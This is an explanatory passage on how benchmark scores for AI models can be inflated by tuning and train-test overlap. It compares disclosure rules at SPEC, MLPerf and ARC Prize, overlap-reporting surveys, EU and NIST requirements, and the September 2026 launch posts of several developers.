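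Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics despite the company's focus on programming. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, although such training might also improve other skills.

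Epoch AI acknowledges on its page about the ECI that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and that the index will then overestimate their models. It adds that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do this more aggressively. If so, these models should score closer to the leading models on the ECI than on less familiar tests. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, but says it would be wrong to attribute their success to overfitting.

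The measured gaps weakly support this suspicion. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the ECI since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. But the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Some of the difference between tests may therefore come from how the lag is calculated.

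### Tasks that developers had little reason to target

A better test of the shared factor is whether it predicts performance on work outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this using time horizons from METR, an evaluation organization. A model's time horizon is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The researchers used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between the combined capability index and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%, so the index was usually a better guide than a single benchmark.

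This is good evidence that models that improve on benchmarks also improve on longer, more practical tasks. It is weaker evidence against tuning, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, which developers have good reason to target. The models also span several years, during which both measures rose, so even a rough index would have predicted much of the difference between old and new models.

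The best scores on Epoch's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to a September 2026 report. Few developers are likely to have trained specifically for furniture assembly, so most of the rise probably came from broader improvements, perhaps in understanding diagrams.

The result was less favourable when Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. An expert scored 20 out of 21. All three models stayed far below that and showed almost no improvement with practice, though Epoch expects that they would beat many inexperienced people on a first attempt. Their high benchmark scores evidently did not come with the ability to learn this game from experience,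 which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of abstract intelligence are poor guides to useful work. They would judge a model by its average performance across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that a single hidden ability underlies it. Their only evidence is two charts, one of which shows that ARC-AGI scores and LMArena ratings follow different trends. Since LMArena rewards a style that voters like, as the Llama 4 case showed, that disagreement could reflect a weakness in either benchmark.

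Models can also become familiar with a test that was once new to them. *Earthborne Rangers* is now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so developers who want a higher index have a reason to train their models on it.

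## What developers are asked to disclose

The methods described so far try to work out from the outside what a developer usually knows already, such as which tasks the model practised and how many versions its staff tried. Readers could interpret a self-reported score much more easily if the developer published these eight facts with it:

1. Which questions it used, including the benchmark's version, the split and the number of questions. Mistakes are easy here. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists the Tiny Recursive Model's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 as a result on public training puzzles, but the score came from public evaluation puzzles.
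2. Whether the model trained on the official training split or on lookalike tasks, and on how many.
3. How the developer searched the training data for test questions, what counted as a match, how many questions matched, and the score without them.
4. The harness, including prompts, tools, memory features and limits on time or turns.
5. The number of attempts at each question, the effort setting, and the rule for turning several runs into one number.
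6. How many model versions, prompts and settings the developer tried on the benchmark before publishing. Meta's private variants on LMArena show why this matters.
7. Any money paid to the benchmark's owner, and any ownership of the questions or access to them, as with OpenAI and FrontierMath.
8. Who measured each competitor's score, and with what setup.

### SPEC's rules for processors

Server and processor makers also publish their own benchmark scores, but under stricter rules. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit, supplies its benchmarks as source code. Testers use a compiler to turn that code into programs the computer can run, and a compiler tuned to the benchmark can raise the score without making the computer faster at anything else.

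SPEC's rules for its CPU 2026 benchmarks require testers to publish a "base" result, for which they must compile every program in a suite with the same set of optimizations. Testers may also publish a "peak" result, for which they can choose different optimizations for each program. Buyers can therefore always see what a machine can do without tuning for individual programs. OpenAI's practice of publishing the highest score across effort settings is closer to a peak result.

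SPEC also limits the effect of lucky runs. A tester either runs each program three times and reports the median, or runs it twice and reports the slower time. But testers may try as many compiler settings as they like before the official run to find the best ones.

In early 2024, SPEC ruled against an optimization in Intel's compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 results, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors. According to the warning, the compiler used advance knowledge of the code and data in one test, xalancbmk, which converts documents between formats. SPEC left the results online for historical reference but stopped publishing new ones that used the optimization.

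The hardware site Phoronix estimated that the optimization could raise a processor's overall integer score by 9%. Because that score is the geometric mean of ten tests, a single test would have to run 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as fast to raise it that much. In one of the flagged results, which SPEC (2023) published, an xFusion server scored 449 on xalancbmk and 282 overall. If Phoronix's estimate applies to that server, its scores without the optimization would have been about 190 and 259.

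Outsiders could also see the effect. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a flagged result with one for a newer, slightly faster Intel processor, tested with a compiler that no longer had the optimization. The newer processor was faster on nine of the ten tests but much slower on xalancbmk. An unusually high score on one AI benchmark is a similar clue to benchmark-specific tuning, but it is harder to confirm because nobody can switch off part of a model's training and rerun the test, as an engineer can with a compiler optimization.

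SPEC based its ruling on a general requirement in SPEC's 2017 rules, which concerned the maturity of performance methods. The 2026 rules add a ban on "benchmark specials", meaning optimizations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that they do not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world programs. They also explain how to recognize one:

- An optimization is a benchmark special if it recognizes the benchmark by name or similar information, contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
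- It is not a benchmark special if it speeds up part of at least one independent real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it switched on and off.
- If the evidence meets both of these conditions or neither, more subjective signs decide, such as whether the circumstances that trigger the optimization would ever occur in a real program.

The 1.75% threshold is low. An optimization that doubled the speed of a benchmark and made one other program 2% faster would meet it. Even so, the rule is right to judge a method by whether it helps with work that nobody wrote for the test.

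SPEC's licence requires anyone who publishes a result to follow the rules or label the figure an estimate. SPEC assumes that testers are honest and does not employ independent auditors. It encourages peer review and expects that others can reproduce each result with products that ordinary customers can buy. Enforcement can be slow. The xFusion result appeared in April 2023, and the copy with the warning is dated January 2024. By then, Intel had already removed the optimization from its newer compiler.

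### MLPerf's ban on detecting the benchmark

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, mostly measures how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Its *Inference rules* prohibit systems from detecting a benchmark and changing their behavior in response, and from storing any information about the content of the test data. They also invalidate any result that others cannot replicate. Submitters learn the seed for the test's random numbers only a week before the deadline, which leaves little time to fit a system to the resulting sequence.

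*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that the organizers supply the data, the software that sends the questions and the program that checks the answers, while the submitter supplies the system. It also reports a ban on optimizations that exploit knowledge of the benchmark or dataset and would not work in production. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company that publishes a score MLCommons has not reviewed must call it "unverified".

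These rules fit AI capability tests only partly. The inference benchmark prohibits retraining because it compares systems that run a given model, whereas a capability test compares models trained in different ways. A ban on storing test data would still make sense, since it amounts to a ban on contamination. A ban on treating benchmarks differently would be much harder to enforce, because a model can learn to recognize a benchmark's format without anyone intending it, as Gemini 3 may have done with ARC's colours.

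### ARC Prize's labels and sponsors

ARC Prize has the most detailed rules of this kind for an AI capability test. It labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with the harness used. Only the makers of verified submissions may display its badge, and only next to verified scores. Anyone else may publish a score on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize asks them to say which data they used, explain how they ran the test and make clear that the result is unverified.

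Money from AI companies creates a conflict of interest. When ARC Prize announced its verification programme, it also announced that five AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize promises in its policy that sponsors get no access to hidden puzzles and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab's models. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but does not check every result. Sponsors' money could still influence decisions informally, but ARC Prize discloses its donors, so readers know about the funding.

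The policy does less to prevent selective publication. ARC Prize promises to publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of its release. If a lab had three candidate versions tested and released only the best, the promise would not cover the other two. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, but the policy sets no limit on how many versions a lab may submit.

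The policy's $10,000 cap on each semi-private evaluation also appears to be out of date. ARC Prize's own figures for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 run from about $17,000 to $50,000. These figures use retail prices, so ARC Prize may have paid less.

For commercial models, ARC Prize normally requires more than $10 million a month in revenue from the developer's API. It reasons that a company with many paying customers has to make its models good at many things, which discourages overfitting. That is plausible, but a high benchmark score also helps sell a model, so commercial pressure can encourage overfitting too.

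The largest gap is that ARC Prize's policy does not require developers to disclose whether they trained on puzzles that resemble the benchmark's. ARC Prize reserves its sanctions for conduct such as targeting the evaluation sets. A score can therefore carry the badge even if much of it comes from tuning on such puzzles.

### How many developers report overlap

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, argue that anyone who publishes a score on a public test should also release the training data or publish statistics on how much of the test it contains. They compare this to the statistical convention of publishing a confidence interval with an estimate. They prefer "overlap" to "contamination" because they think it is not always bad, though readers still need to know about it.

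Researchers examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer gave specific figures for the overlap between training and test data and clearly explained how it measured that overlap. Nine models passed. Four had open training data, and the other five were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about its method. The researchers found no overlap analysis for the remaining 20.

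A developer could pass with a weak analysis, because the researchers did not judge the quality of each method. GPT-4 passed, yet they also cite it as an example of a misleading claim. OpenAI reported no contamination in the Codeforces programming problems it had used, but in a later outside check GPT-4 solved all ten older problems and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues believe overlap statistics would have revealed the problem, but GPT-4's pass makes this doubtful, because a developer can publish an overlap analysis and still miss some contamination.

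*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more of the eight facts. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, including whether each company disclosed the tasks it had optimized its model for in the later stages of training, the purpose of its synthetic data, and the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its tests. The average score was 41 out of 100.

None of the 13 companies disclosed train-test overlap. Even IBM, which scored 95 overall and met every indicator about data and computing resources, did not. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all passed the 2024 survey with earlier models. Their failure a year later suggests that they had become less open, although the index may have required more detail than the survey. The index also left out nonprofit developers, which are among the most likely to publish their training data.

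### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

SPEC and ARC Prize can enforce their rules only against people who want to use their benchmarks or badges. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new models to document training, testing and evaluation results, and to give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them with up-to-date methods and document their criteria and metrics.

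Most of the information that the EU's AI Act requires from developers goes to regulators, so it doesn't directly help customers reading the benchmark scores published with a new model. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but a broad description of data sources can leave out whether they trained the model for a particular benchmark. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or by other means.

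In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations document their test sets, metrics and testing tools, which covers several of the eight facts. But the framework is voluntary, and organizations can document these details internally without publishing them.

### Three launches in September 2026

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra discloses much about the setup and very little about training. The table compares the post with the eight facts.

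| Fact | What the launch post contains |
|---|---|
| Questions used | Versions or subsets for some tests, but no split for ARC-AGI |
| Practice on similar tasks | A mention of "targeted training for professional environments", with no link to particular benchmarks |
| Overlap search | No method or figures |
| Harness | Details for a few tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierCode |
| Attempts and selection | The highest score at any effort setting; attempts per task for SRE-Bench |
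| Variants tried | No figure |
| Ties to benchmark owners | Nothing, even though OpenAI funded FrontierMath |
| Competitors' scores | Sources for some, including OpenAI's own tests of Claude models on HealthBench |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

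The 61-point drop doesn't measure how much exposure helped, because OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit within the test's rules, and the others may be harder than the old ones. The new test gives better evidence about the difference between models. Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 27.5 points when Sol ran with fewer limits. That is about two standard errors with only 20 flaws, so some of Astra's advantage probably comes from ability that extends to new flaws.

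Google and Meta launched Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 in the same week. According to *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026), both companies explain where they got their competitors' scores. Google used developers' own figures unless it noted otherwise, and took one of the scores for Anthropic's Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. Meta chose scores from its own tests, official leaderboards and other developers' publications. Marie found that OpenAI's table also repeated whole groups of Anthropic's numbers.

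Marie does not object to copying a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. But a developer may run its new model with the latest harness and the best settings, and put the result beside an older or less favourable score for a competitor. Readers then mistake the table for a controlled comparison.

Anthropic and Meta report very different AutomationBench scores for the same models. Anthropic gives 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for Sol, while Meta gives 50.3% and 46.7%. Both models score more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, and Opus 5's lead shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.6. The cause could be the harness, the scoring, the benchmark version or some combination of them. Because the discrepancies are this large, Marie sees little meaning in Muse Spark's narrow lead on the programming test DeepSWE. Meta reports 75.4% for Muse Spark, OpenAI 74.1% for Astra and Google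 73.7% for Gemini.

Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1, from the same week, is better than OpenAI's post in one respect, because it usually gives the number of trials behind each score. That helps readers estimate the error due to chance, but chance is the smallest of the unknowns. A reader who knows the standard error but not what the model was trained on still can't tell how well the score predicts performance on other work.

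### Objections to disclosure

Companies have reasons to keep their training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from revealing what they trained on, and investment in computing that they may see as a competitive advantage. Its main counterexample is IBM, which met all 34 indicators about data, computing and other inputs. IBM shows that full disclosure is possible, but a company competing to build the strongest model may have more to lose than IBM.

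As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers publish overlap statistics without releasing their training data. For benchmarks of mathematics problems or puzzles, these statistics would reveal almost nothing confidential. For benchmarks made from news articles or books, they could show that the developer trained the model on copyrighted text. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to withhold overlap statistics for news and book benchmarks than for mathematics and puzzles, and it is a poor reason to withhold the number of model versions tested.

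Searching trillions of words for every benchmark would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues limit the work by asking only about the public benchmarks on which a developer reports scores, and they let the developer choose the method. Some developers, such as Apple, already filter test questions out of their data, so they could report what they removed with little extra work. Searching for reworded questions takes more work, but the reported figure would be less informative without it.

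Overlap figures are also hard to compare because developers use different matching rules and some matches are harmless, such as quotations from newspapers. Zhang and colleagues accept these limits but argue that outsiders without access to the data have even worse methods. The researchers proposed a standard procedure with shared benchmarks and software. The companies Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted it, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives.

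A deeper problem with a rule about lookalike tasks is that nobody can say exactly how similar is too similar. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which describes another MLCommons benchmark, accepts that no written rule can separate acceptable methods from overly specific ones in every case, and leaves hard cases to a "spirit jury". As a rule of thumb, the jury should allow a method that would do something reasonable on an unseen task without further human engineering. The rules forbid looking up answers calculated in advance for a particular task.

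SPEC's test on independent programs is another way to handle unclear cases. An AI developer could do the equivalent by publishing results from training with and without its practice tasks. A duty to disclose also needs a less precise boundary than a ban does, because the developer can describe its practice tasks, say how many there were and explain why it made them, and readers can then decide whether they were too similar.

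Developers who disclose problems with their scores may be at a disadvantage if their competitors stay silent. Cursor's warning about Grok 4.5 made a strong CursorBench score look doubtful, while a company that had the same kind of leak but gave no warning would have kept the full benefit of its score. Zhang and colleagues hope that growing awareness will give developers more incentive to report overlap. There is little sign of this so far. Only seven companies submitted reports for the 2025 transparency index, half as many as the year before.

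Benchmark owners can reduce this penalty by requiring the same disclosure from everyone. SPEC does so through its licence, and ARC Prize could require a statement about practice tasks before granting its badge. Developers could still publish unverified scores on public questions, but readers who saw no badge would then know that the developer might not have disclosed how it prepared the model.
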